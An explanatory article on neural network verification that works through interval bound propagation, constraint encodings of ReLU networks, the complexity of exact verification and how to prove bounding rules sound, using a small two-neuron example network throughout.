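# Verifying neural networks by encoding output bounds as logical constraints

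## What is a verifier asked to prove about a neural network?

A verifier is a computer program that tries to prove that a trained neural network has a stated property on every input in a given set. The set usually contains infinitely many inputs, so the verifier cannot test them one by one and has to reason about all of them together. Neural network verification borrows its techniques from formal methods, the part of computer science that proves ordinary software correct. A common test case is ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its 45 small networks take in the speed and course of the aircraft and of an intruder and advise whether to turn.

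A verifier can only prove a property that can be stated mathematically. This rules out the most obvious one, such as that a classifier recognises cats correctly, because nobody can define mathematically what a picture of a cat is. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that people use deep learning for such tasks precisely because they cannot write the task down. Narrower properties can be proved. For example, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that ACAS Xu networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the intruding aircraft is far enough away. Another common property is robustness, which means that small changes to an input leave the network's label for it unchanged.

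Many verifiers approach such questions by computing a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value. If the bounds on the output exclude every forbidden value, the property holds.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A feed-forward network is a sequence of layers, each of which passes its output to the next. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a matrix of weights A, a vector of biases b and an activation function f. The layer turns an input vector x into f(Ax + b). The expression Ax + b is an affine map, which means each of its outputs is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The activation function is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer. Its value before the ReLU is its pre-activation, z, and its value afterwards is its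 activation, a. The ReLU is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise. The last layer often has no ReLU.

The example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- a1 = ReLU(z1) and a2 = ReLU(z2)
- y = a1 + a2

For the input x1 = 0.5, x2 = −0.8, we get z1 = −0.3 and z2 = 1.3. The first ReLU is inactive, so a1 = 0, while a2 = 1.3. The output is y = 1.3.

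An input box is the set of inputs in which each coordinate lies between a given lower and upper limit. For the example network the box is −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, a square. The true range of a neuron or an output is the exact set of values that it takes as the input moves over the box. With only two ReLUs, four cases cover everything the example network can do:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | y equals | Largest y in the box |
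|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 2·x1 | 2 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| inactive | active | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

No activation is negative, so y cannot fall below 0. With x2 = 0, y takes every value from 0 to 2 as x1 moves from 0 to 1. The true range of y is therefore [0, 2].

An output property is a condition on the outputs that should hold for every input in the box. For the example network, the property y ≤ 2.5 is true, but y ≤ 1.9 is false because the input (1, 0) gives y = 2.

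### Why testing cannot settle the matter

The property y ≤ 1.999 is false, because y = 2 wherever x1 = 1. But the inputs that violate it fill only about 1/4,000 of the square, so a thousand test points drawn at random would miss all of them about 78% of the time. Testing x1 = 1 would reveal the failure immediately, but that input is easy to think of only because the network is tiny. Testing cannot prove a true property such as y ≤ 2, because even if every test passes, infinitely many inputs remain unchecked.

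Testing on a fine grid also leaves the inputs between grid points unchecked. Katz and colleagues object to an earlier method for this reason. It replaced the neighbourhood of an input with finitely many points, and its guarantee assumes that nothing irregular happens between them.

Searching more cleverly for violations still can't prove that none exist. Attack methods such as projected gradient descent follow the slope of the network's output towards a violation. They find many failures that random sampling would miss, but they can still miss some. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the yearly contest in which organisers run rival verifiers on shared problems. One of its problem sets, SoundnessBench, contains networks with counterexamples planted where such attacks have trouble finding them,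 which exposes verifiers that treat a failed attack as a proof.

One entrant, SobolBox, uses only sampling and optimisation. It reports a property as proved when the outputs it has computed stay clear of a violation, and its own description calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". In the main track it gave 204 such verdicts, and the organisers counted two incorrect results against it in total. That record is respectable, but none of the 204 verdicts is backed by a proof.

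### From a property to a formula

A verifier expresses the question as a logical formula so that it can reason about all inputs at once. A formula combines constraints with "and", "or" and "not". A constraint is a condition on variables, such as x1 ≤ 1 or z1 = x1 + x2. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values to its variables makes it true, unsatisfiable if none does, and valid if every assignment does.

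Output properties have the form "A implies B", where A is the statement that the input lies in the box and all the other variables have the values the network computes from it, and B is the desired property. This implication fails only when A is true and B is false, so it is valid exactly when "A and not B" is unsatisfiable. A solver can therefore prove the property by showing that no point violates it, without checking infinitely many points individually.

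For the property y ≤ 2.5, the formula "A and not B" requires all of the following together:

- −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- a1 = ReLU(z1) and a2 = ReLU(z2)
- y = a1 + a2
- y > 2.5

No values of the variables satisfy this list, so the property holds. With 1.9 in place of 2.5, the list has a solution, x1 = 1, x2 = 0, which is also a counterexample to the property. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) explains that a query normally contains the negation of what the user wants to prove, so "unsat" means the property holds.

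Everything in the list is linear except the two ReLUs. Bollig writes a = ReLU(z) as "z ≤ 0 and a = 0, or z > 0 and a = z". The "or" makes this constraint difficult, and the solvers in use differ mainly in how they can handle it. A linear programming solver decides whether a set of linear equations and inequalities can all hold at once, and it can also find the solution that maximizes a linear expression. A mixed-integer programming solver decides the same question when some of the variables must be whole numbers. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a formula over numbers, with "and", "or" and "not" in any arrangement, can be made true.

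Mixed-integer programming encodes a ReLU by adding a 0-or-1 variable that records whether the ReLU is active. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) describes a version whose constraints also need constants at least as large as any value the pre-activation can reach, so even an exact method of this kind has to start from bounds on those values.

A verifier can also remove the "or" by case splitting, which replaces the query with two simpler ones, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive. Once the verifier has split on every ReLU, only linear programs remain. The table above shows this procedure done by hand. In each of its four cases, y is at most 2, which contradicts y > 2.5.

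### Three possible answers

A verifier may report that the property is proved, or refute it by supplying an input from the box that violates it. It may also return "unknown" because it ran out of time or its method was too coarse to decide.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. Neither is worth much alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "proved" is complete. In practice soundness matters more, because an "unknown" wastes some of the user's time, while a false "proved" may lead to a faulty network being used in an aircraft. The competition's scoring reflects this: a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an "unknown" earns none, and an incorrect result loses 150.

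The organisers also need a rule for disputes, because for most problems nobody knows the right answer beforehand. When two tools give different verdicts, the one that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. A verdict of "proved" can't be checked this simply unless the verifier also outputs a certificate that a separate program can check.

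### What an exact answer costs

A verifier that is sound and complete and always finishes would make looser methods unnecessary if it were also fast, but there is strong reason to think that no such verifier can be fast on every network. Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that the exact problem, deciding whether some input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs, is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP, and nobody has found one.

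The proof builds a network out of a logic puzzle. In the puzzle, 3-SAT, there are true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each of which offers three alternatives, such as "p or q or not r". The question is whether some choice of truth values satisfies every clause. Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then "not x" is 1 − x, and a clause with alternatives q1, q2 and q3 becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

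which is 1 if at least one alternative is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up its n clauses, and the query asks whether the output can equal n. Since an input box also admits values such as 0.5, the construction needs extra neurons to exclude them. Bollig's version uses ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5, which is 0 exactly when x is 0 or 1. A fast exact verifier would therefore solve 3-SAT fast, which nobody knows how to do. The competition puts the same idea to practical use. One of its problem sets encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas as networks, so that the organisers know the right verdict in advance.

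The theorem is correct, but its original proof had gaps. Sälzer and Lange found that the treatment of in-between values did not quite work. They also found that the argument for membership in NP, which was to guess a counterexample and run the network on it, never showed that some counterexample is short enough to write down. They repaired both parts, and proved membership in NP by guessing which ReLUs are active and solving the linear program that remains. This shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, but otherwise it is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

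Strictly speaking, the theorem concerns the search for a counterexample. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, which Bollig classes as coNP-complete. It is no easier to solve, and it is not known whether every property that holds has a short proof.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that the hard cases do not depend on exact weights. Under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on every starting network, even after small random changes to every weight and bias. This result is about the worst starting networks and does not imply that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

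In practice, trained networks are easier to verify than the theorem might suggest. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allow up to 2^300 cases, about 2 followed by 90 zeros, but Katz and colleagues' solver splits a ReLU only when it has to and never came near splitting all 300. Solving time still rises steeply with the size of the box. For one of their test inputs, the solver took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 per coordinate alters the advice, and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for changes of up to 0.1. In 2026 the competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Larger image classifiers remain difficult. In a separate trial of α,β-CROWN on six of them, 14 percent of the queries for one network were unfinished after 1,000 seconds each.

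Bounds are attractive because a verifier can compute them layer by layer in a single pass, without splitting into cases. The computed bounds can be wider than the true range, so the verifier remains sound but is no longer complete. If it establishes only that y lies between 0 and 4 in the example network, it has proved y ≤ 5 but must answer "unknown" to y ≤ 2.5, even though that is true.

How much this loses in practice depends on the problems. The competition included a deliberately simple entrant, SuperSimple, which runs an attack and then computes bounds without splitting cases. It proved 544 properties, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982. The comparison somewhat understates what bounds can prove, because several of the problem sets had already been filtered to remove properties that simple bounds could prove. α,β-CROWN also relies on bounds throughout, and splits cases where they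 are too loose.

Albarghouthi traces this approach to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing showed that a small program was correct by proving one lemma for each instruction and then combining the lemmas. In a neural network, the lemmas are the lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, which are derived from the bounds for the previous layer.

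## How are a layer's lower and upper bounds written as constraints?

A bound encoding is a set of constraints that defines a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron from the bounds of earlier layers. In the simplest, the interval encoding, each layer passes only these two numbers per neuron to the next. A bounding rule, called an abstract transformer in the literature, specifies how to compute a neuron's bounds for one operation. The interval encoding needs one such rule for affine maps and another for activation functions.

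### Affine maps and the sign of a weight

If x lies between 1 and 3, then 2x lies between 2 and 6, with each bound on 2x coming from the matching bound on x. With a negative weight, the lower bound comes from the upper bound on x and vice versa, so −2x lies between −6 and −2. Albarghouthi covers both cases with one rule. If an input has weight c and lies between l and u, the lower bound on its weighted value is the smaller of c·l and c·u, and the upper bound is the larger. The lower bounds are then summed over all the inputs, as are the upper bounds.

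A trained network's weights are fixed numbers, so the verifier knows their signs and can sort them in advance. It splits the weight matrix W into W⁺, which keeps the positive entries and has zeros elsewhere, and W⁻, which does the same with the negative entries. If the vectors l and u hold the bounds on the layer's inputs and b holds its biases, the bounds on its pre-activations are

- l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b
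- u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

In the first layer of the example network, the rows of W are (1, 1) for z1 and (1, −1) for z2. The only non-zero entry of W⁻ is the −1, so only z2's bounds require swapping an input's lower and upper bounds. The lower bound on z2 is the lower bound on x1 minus the upper bound on x2, because z2 is smallest when x1 is as small and x2 as large as the box allows.

The ReLU rule is l′ = max(0, l) and u′ = max(0, u). ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so its smallest output occurs at the smallest input and its largest at the largest. Applying the function to both bounds also works for sigmoid and tanh, which always increase. It fails for the absolute value, which is 1 at both ends of [−1, 1] but 0 in the middle.

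### The constraints for the example network

Write l(z1) and u(z1) for the bounds on z1, and likewise for the other quantities. The encoding then has 14 variables and 14 constraints:

| Quantity | Lower bound | Upper bound | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | l(x1) = −1 | u(x1) = 1 | [−1, 1] |
| x2 | l(x2) = −1 | u(x2) = 1 | [−1, 1] |
| z1 | l(z1) = l(x1) + l(x2) | u(z1) = u(x1) + u(x2) | [−2, 2] |
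| z2 | l(z2) = l(x1) − u(x2) | u(z2) = u(x1) − l(x2) | [−2, 2] |
| a1 | l(a1) = max(0, l(z1)) | u(a1) = max(0, u(z1)) | [0, 2] |
| a2 | l(a2) = max(0, l(z2)) | u(a2) = max(0, u(z2)) | [0, 2] |
| y | l(y) = l(a1) + l(a2) | u(y) = u(a1) + u(a2) | [0, 4] |

Each row depends only on the rows above it, so solving the rows from top to bottom gives the only solution. The interval for y is twice as wide as its true range of [0, 2].

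### What the bounds cost to compute

Running an affine layer with m inputs and n outputs on a single input takes one product of a matrix and a vector, or mn multiplications. The sign split takes four such products, and *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) accordingly puts the cost of bounding a whole network at four evaluations of it. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, obtain the same bounds with two products. They describe each interval by its centre, μ = (l + u)/2, and its radius, r = (u − l)/2, and compute

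- μ′ = Wμ + b
- r′ = |W|r

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The swap disappears from the radius because a weight's sign only decides which way the output moves when an input leaves its centre, and the interval extends equally far in both directions. In the example network, a1 and a2 both have centre 1 and radius 1, so y has centre 2 and radius 2, which is [0, 4] again. For the ReLU the verifier converts back to l and u and makes two comparisons per neuron.

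Computing all the bounds takes about twice the work of running the network once, regardless of the size of the input box. If a solver receives the encoding as a formula, the formula has two variables per neuron, and its length grows in proportion to the number of weights.

### Why the bounds are exact at first and loose later

The interval encoding gives exact bounds for each neuron in the first layer. The coordinates of a point in an input box vary independently, so each input can take whichever endpoint maximizes or minimizes a given neuron's value. Here z1 reaches its maximum of 2 at the corner (1, 1), and z2 reaches its maximum of 2 at (1, −1). The ReLU rule then gives [0, 2] for both a1 and a2, and these ranges are also exact. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses only interval arithmetic for the first layer because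 no other method could improve on it there.

The bounds lose precision when the next layer adds a1 and a2. They allow a sum of 4, which is impossible because a1 = 2 requires x2 = 1 and a2 = 2 requires x2 = −1. When one activation is 2, the other is 0. The constraints in the table cannot express this because they include the bounds on x2 but not x2 itself, so nothing links the two neurons after the bounds on z1 and z2 are computed.

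The pairs (a1, a2) that the network can produce fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), but the two intervals allow the square from (0, 0) to (2, 2), which has twice the area. The square is an over-approximation, a set that contains every real behaviour of the network and possibly some impossible ones. The value y = 4 occurs only at the corner (2, 2), which the network cannot produce. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes such combinations of neuron values as "individually feasible but not jointly realizable".

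Albarghouthi's smallest example of this lost dependency is a network with no ReLU that computes x + (−x), which is always 0. For x in [0, 1], the interval for −x is [−1, 0], and adding the two intervals gives [−1, 1]. This result is loose because describing a layer by separate intervals drops the relation between its values, even though the negation and addition rules each return the tightest interval possible for the intervals they receive.

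For affine maps, the radius formula shows how much looser layer-by-layer interval bounds are than the true range. Without its ReLUs, the example network would compute z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which has radius 2. The interval bounds give radius 4 because they multiply the absolute values of the two weight matrices, so the contributions of x2 are never negative and cannot cancel. The true radius comes from multiplying the matrices first, which cancels those contributions, and then taking absolute values.

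In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) prove a general version of this comparison for layers that repeatedly apply an affine step to their own output. If all the weights are non-negative, nothing can cancel and the intervals stay exact. If the weights have mixed signs, the error can compound. In one of their examples, each step shrinks the true state by a factor of about 0.85 and then adds an input of size at most ε, while the interval widens by a factor of 1.2. The true state stays within about 4.7ε of zero, but the interval bounds exceed 22,000ε after 50 steps.

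If no ReLU separates two affine maps, the verifier can avoid the loss by merging them before computing bounds. Gowal and colleagues do this at the end of a classifier, where the last layer has no ReLU and the property usually concerns the difference between two outputs. Suppose the example network had a second output, y2 = a1, with interval [0, 2]. Subtracting this interval from y's interval, [0, 4], gives [−2, 4] for y − y2. Merging first gives y − y2 = a2, which lies in [0, 2], so y is never less than y2. If a ReLU separates the maps, they can't be merged, and the verifier needs constraints that involve more than one neuron, such as linear relaxations, to recover the lost dependencies between neurons.

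### Bounds as numbers, as variables and as limits

A verifier that knows the weights and the box can compute the table's l and u as numbers by evaluating the rules in order, without a solver. If a solver then checks the result, it only has to compare constants, such as 4 ≤ 5. The bounds can still be computed as numbers when each weight can lie anywhere in an interval, as *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) shows for networks whose weights follow a probability distribution. The minimum and maximum of a product w·x then occur at end points of the two intervals, so the verifier tries all four combinations.

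The bounds have to be variables when something they depend on is unknown. Suppose the example network's box is −r ≤ x1 ≤ r and −r ≤ x2 ≤ r, with r unknown. The constraints then give u(y) = 4r, so the interval encoding proves y ≤ 2.5 for every r up to 0.625, although the property holds up to r = 1.25. As long as the weights are fixed, the formula is in linear real arithmetic, where each basic condition compares a weighted sum of real variables with a constant. Each max(0, ·) adds an "or", which an SMT solver can handle.

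The constraints are harder to solve when weights are unknown. If an unknown w replaces the −1 in the example network, then z2 = x1 + w·x2, and the upper bound on z2 over the original box is 1 + w if w is positive and 1 − w if it is negative. The solver has to consider both signs, but each case is still linear. If the weight v of a2 in the output is also unknown, the upper bound on y contains v·u(a2), a product of two unknowns, so the formula belongs to non-linear real arithmetic. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) needs such formulas because it checks bounding rules for all weights at once. Solvers can decide these formulas in principle, but the worst-case running time is doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

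*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) shows how to keep the problem linear when some weights are variables. Its tool, PREPARED, changes a network's weights as little as possible so that a desired property provably holds. It varies weights only in the first layer it edits and varies only biases in later layers, so no two unknowns are multiplied together.

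PREPARED also avoids the "or" in the ReLU rule. An upper bound can safely be higher than necessary, so the two inequalities u′ ≥ 0 and u′ ≥ u can replace u′ = max(0, u). The lower bound can't be handled the same way, because l′ ≤ max(0, l) means "l′ ≤ 0 or l′ ≤ l". Tao and Thakur instead set l′ = c·l, with c a constant between 0 and 1, which is never above max(0, l). The result is a linear program. PREPARED solved all 423 editing problems taken from the 2022 verification competition, while two baselines that combined older editing methods with a verifier solved 185 and 117.

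The third use puts the neurons' actual values into the formula as variables and the bounds as constants that limit them. Limits alone are weak: 0 ≤ a1 ≤ 2, 0 ≤ a2 ≤ 2 and y = a1 + a2 still allow y = 4. Tjeng and colleagues combine the limits with the 0-or-1 variable that mixed-integer programming gives each ReLU. For a1 = ReLU(z1) with z1 in [−2, 2], and with d1 as that variable, their constraints are

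- a1 ≥ 0 and a1 ≥ z1
- a1 ≤ 2·d1
- a1 ≤ z1 + 2·(1 − d1)

If d1 = 1, the first and last lines force a1 = z1. If d1 = 0, the first two force a1 = 0. One 2 is the upper bound on z1, and the other is the lower bound with its sign reversed. These constraints are in mixed-integer linear arithmetic and describe the ReLU exactly. With the affine equations included, the solver therefore finds that y is at most 2, even though the bounds in them came from the interval encoding.

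Loose bounds therefore slow the solver here but don't change the answer. A ReLU whose pre-activation bounds have the same sign needs no 0-or-1 variable, so tighter bounds remove more of these variables. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the bounds for a handwritten-digit classifier over all possible images instead of the small box around the image in question, the average time to solve the main problem rose from 0.08 to 56.47 seconds. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses interval bounds to speed up a search for the input features that are enough to determine a network's decision. The bounds answer some queries without the solver and simplify the constraints of the rest, which together cut the time by up to 89 percent.

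Bounds that are too narrow can change the solver's answer. If the constraints for a1 and a2 used 0.9 as the upper bound on both pre-activations, no solution could have y above 1.8, so the solver would report the false property y ≤ 1.9 as proved.

### From interval arithmetic to interval bound propagation

Interval arithmetic is older than program analysis. Scientists have long used it to track how measurement errors accumulate through a calculation, and *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* traces it to a 1958 paper by Sunaga. Xie and Alanwar credit Moore's 1966 work with extending it from single operations to whole expressions, by replacing each operation with its interval version and composing the results. In 1977 Cousot and Cousot introduced abstract interpretation, a general theory of running a program on descriptions of sets, such as intervals,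 instead of on individual values. Albarghouthi dates the first use of intervals in neural network verification to 2018, but Tjeng and colleagues point to a 2017 paper by Cheng and colleagues that already used them.

Gowal and colleagues studied the method under the name interval bound propagation (IBP) and mainly used it for training. Because the bounds take so little computation, the researchers could calculate them at every training step and penalise the network whenever the worst outputs the bounds allowed would change the label. On a small digit classifier, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds with IBP, 1.5 seconds with ordinary training and two minutes with a rival method based on tighter bounds.

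Training of this kind produces networks on which interval bounds are nearly tight. For a digit classifier, with each input pixel allowed to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, interval bounds alone failed to certify 8.21 percent of the test images. A mixed-integer solver with a linear program as its fallback, which needs far more computation, failed on 8.05 percent. The gap was wider on a harder set of colour photographs, where interval bounds failed on 55.88 percent and the solver on 49.98 percent.

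The results do not carry over to networks in general. In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) tried several bounding methods on 30 robustness problems for digit classifiers, in the style of the verification competition. They proved none of the problems with interval bounds, and between 6 and 13 with methods that keep linear relations between neurons. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports a matching pattern in current practice, where IBP is the usual choice for training and verifiers that split cases tend to use tighter bounds.

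## What exactly must be proved for the bounds to be sound?

Before anyone relies on a bound encoding, someone has to prove that its bounds never exclude a value the network produces. Bounds that are too narrow can lead a solver to prove something false.

### The soundness theorem

Let f(x) be the network's output on the input x. The theorem to prove about an encoding is:

- For every x in the input box, and every l and u that satisfy the encoding, l(y) ≤ f(x) ≤ u(y).

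The 14 constraints for the example network have exactly one solution, in which l(y) = 0 and u(y) = 4. For this network, the theorem therefore means that 0 ≤ f(x) ≤ 4 for every x in the square, which is true because f(x) always lies in [0, 2].

The words "every l and u" matter when an encoding has more than one solution, as with PREPARED's inequalities for the ReLU, u′ ≥ 0 and u′ ≥ u. For u = 2, they allow u′ to be 2, 3 or even 1,000. A solver may return any value that satisfies the inequalities, so every such value must be a sound bound.

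The theorem guarantees only that the interval contains the true range. It does not guarantee that some input gives y = 4, or even y = 3. An encoding that set l(y) = −1,000,000 and u(y) = 1,000,000 would also satisfy the theorem, so a soundness proof doesn't show how tight the bounds are. The stronger statement, that the constraints determine the true range, is false for the example network. Making it true for every network would require computing exact ranges, which is at least as hard as solving 3-SAT.

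### One obligation per operation

A proof about the whole network at once would have to follow every neuron simultaneously. It is easier to prove a separate statement for each operation. Suppose an operation g takes the inputs v1, …, vk, and its bounding rule produces the bounds l′ and u′. The local obligation for g is:

- If every input lies between its own bounds, and l′ and u′ satisfy the rule's constraints, then l′ ≤ g(v1, …, vk) ≤ u′.

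This is a proof obligation, a logical statement that we must prove valid before trusting a bound or a verdict. Proof obligations are also commonly called verification conditions. *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (2026) defines a verification condition as a proposition whose proof guarantees that a program has the desired property.

The local obligation mentions neither the input box nor any other layer. Induction joins the obligations into the theorem:

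1. List the quantities so that each comes after those it depends on. For the example network the list is x1, x2, z1, z2, a1, a2, y. Choose any x in the box and any l and u that satisfy the encoding.
2. The inputs x1 and x2 lie between their bounds, because the encoding sets those bounds to the limits of the box.
3. Suppose every quantity up to some point in the list lies between its bounds. The next quantity is the result of an operation on some of them. Since l and u satisfy the whole encoding, they satisfy the constraints for this operation, and the local obligation places the new quantity between its bounds as well.
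4. Repeating this step reaches y, so l(y) ≤ f(x) ≤ u(y).

Since x, l and u were arbitrary, the theorem holds for all of them. The argument covers every hidden neuron as well as the output.

The same induction also works when the layers do not form a single chain. George and colleagues apply it to computation graphs, in which an operation may use results from any earlier operation, by following the order in which the network evaluates the operations. They work in the proof assistant Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

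### Proving the affine and ReLU rules by hand

An affine map computes z = w1·v1 + … + wk·vk + b, where each vi lies between li and ui. Multiplying an inequality by a positive number preserves its direction, and multiplying by a negative number reverses it. Hence

- if wi ≥ 0, then wi·li ≤ wi·vi ≤ wi·ui
- if wi < 0, then wi·ui ≤ wi·vi ≤ wi·li

Summing the left-hand sides and adding b gives the affine rule's lower bound, W⁺l + W⁻u + b, and doing the same with the right-hand sides gives the upper bound. The sum z lies between them, as the local obligation requires. The rule swaps l and u for negative weights because the inequalities reverse in the second line.

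The ReLU rule needs only the fact that if s ≤ t, then max(0, s) ≤ max(0, t). This is true because max(0, t) is at least 0 and at least t, which is at least s. Since a = max(0, z), applying this fact to l ≤ z and z ≤ u gives max(0, l) ≤ a ≤ max(0, u).

Together with the induction, these two proofs establish the theorem for every input box and every network made of affine maps and ReLUs.

### The same obligations as solver queries

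A solver can check an obligation by searching for a counterexample. As with output properties, the query contains the premises and the negation of the conclusion. For z2 = x1 − x2 it reads:

- l(x1) ≤ x1 ≤ u(x1) and l(x2) ≤ x2 ≤ u(x2)
- z2 = x1 − x2
- l(z2) = l(x1) − u(x2) and u(z2) = u(x1) − l(x2)
- z2 < l(z2) or z2 > u(z2)

All nine quantities are variables, including the bounds, so the answer "unsatisfiable" proves the rule for z2 on every box. No solution exists because both cases lead to a contradiction. If z2 < l(z2), then x1 − x2 < l(x1) − u(x2), and adding the premises l(x1) ≤ x1 and x2 ≤ u(x2) cancels every variable and leaves 0 < 0. The other case fails in the same way. Multipliers that combine linear inequalities into such a contradiction are called a Farkas certificate, and here every multiplier is 1.

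The query for a ReLU is:

- l ≤ z ≤ u
- z ≤ 0 and a = 0, or z > 0 and a = z
- l′ = max(0, l) and u′ = max(0, u)
- a < l′ or a > u′

The ReLU, the two maxima and the last line each have two cases, so the solver must check at most 16 sets of linear constraints. One of them has z ≤ 0, a = 0 and a < l′. Then l′ is positive, so l must be positive too, which contradicts l ≤ z ≤ 0. The remaining sets have no solutions either.

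*ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) generates queries of this form automatically from a short description of a bounding rule. The premises of each query are the assumed bounds on the inputs, the condition under which one branch of the rule applies, and the bounds that branch computes. Each branch gets its own query, so a failed query shows which branch contains the mistake.

### The general form

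Abstract interpretation, the theory from which bounding rules come, has a single formula for all such obligations:

if c ⊆ γ(a), then f(c) ⊆ γ(f♯(a)).

The sign ⊆ means "is contained in". In this formula f is a single operation instead of the whole network, and a is a description of a set instead of an activation. The last step of the example network, y = a1 + a2, illustrates each symbol:

| Symbol | Meaning | For y = a1 + a2 |
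|---|---|---|
| f | the operation | addition |
| c | a set of real inputs to the operation | the triangle of pairs (a1, a2) that the network can produce |
| a | a description of a set | the bounds 0 and 2 for a1, and 0 and 2 for a2 |
| γ(a) | all points that fit the description | the square from (0, 0) to (2, 2) |
| f(c) | the results of the operation on c | [0, 2] |
| f♯ | the bounding rule | add the lower bounds and add the upper bounds |
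| f♯(a) | the new description | the bounds 0 and 4 |
| γ(f♯(a)) | all numbers that fit the new description | [0, 4] |

In words, if a description covers all the real inputs to an operation, then the description that the rule computes must cover all the real results. The formula has c ⊆ γ(a) instead of c = γ(a) because the input description may already cover more than the real inputs, as the square does here.

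The formula is about sets, but a solver query requires variables for only a single point. If c contains one point, the formula becomes the local obligation. Conversely, if the local obligation holds for each point, the formula holds for any set, because f(c) consists of the results for the individual points. Singh and colleagues replace the set with a single point when they turn the formula into a solver query in their 2025 work.

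A description can contain linear inequalities between neurons instead of intervals, because neither the formula nor the induction depends on intervals. Only the local obligations then need new proofs.

### What a missing swap does

Suppose a programmer forgets that x2 has a negative weight in z2 = x1 − x2, and writes

- l(z2) = l(x1) − l(x2)
- u(z2) = u(x1) − u(x2)

On the square −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, both bounds are 0, so the encoding gives z2 = 0 for every input. Replacing the correct lines with these two makes the query for z2 satisfiable. One solution is x = (1, −1), where z2 = 2. This is a counterexample to the bounding rule, whatever property the user wanted to prove about the network.

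Testing outputs on this box would not reveal the mistake. The faulty rule gives [0, 0] for a2 and hence [0, 2] for y, which happens to be the true range. It even looks better than the correct rule, which gives the wider interval [0, 4]. But on the smaller box 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.5, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ −0.5, the faulty rule gives y = 1 exactly, although the input (0.5, −1) gives y = 1.5. A verifier that used this rule would report the false property y ≤ 1.2 as proved.

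The example also shows that the local obligations are sufficient for the theorem but not necessary. On the square, the output bounds are correct even though one obligation fails. Their correctness here depends on the box and the rest of the network, so it gives no reason to trust the rule elsewhere.

### Proofs from contradictory bounds

The same mistake can also put the lower bound above the upper bound. If the box fixes x1 at 0 and lets x2 range over [−1, 1], the faulty rule gives l(z2) = 0 − (−1) = 1 and u(z2) = 0 − 1 = −1, so no number satisfies both bounds. Albarghouthi gives a similar example for multiplication, where multiplying the matching ends of [−1, 1] and [−3, −2] produces [3, −2], which isn't an interval.

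If a verifier adds the bound 1 ≤ z2 ≤ −1 to its query, the query has no solution, whatever else it contains. The verifier will then prove both y ≤ −5 and y > −5, because premises that can never all hold imply every conclusion. A proof from such premises is called vacuous.

The contradiction may not be visible in the final bounds. Computing the remaining rows of the table with the faulty numbers gives l(a2) = 1 and u(a2) = 0, but the resulting interval for y is [1, 1], which looks valid. The true range is [0, 1], because y equals the absolute value of x2 on this box.

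Other branches of verification have the same problem. *VerusEval* (2026), which concerns specifications for ordinary programs, notes that every program meets a specification whose precondition can never be true. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces systematic checks for vacuity to a 2001 paper by Beer and colleagues on model checking, a way of proving properties of systems such as hardware designs. They noticed that a rule of the form "whenever A happens, B follows" can pass because A never happens. Commercial model checkers now routinely check for such cases after a property passes.

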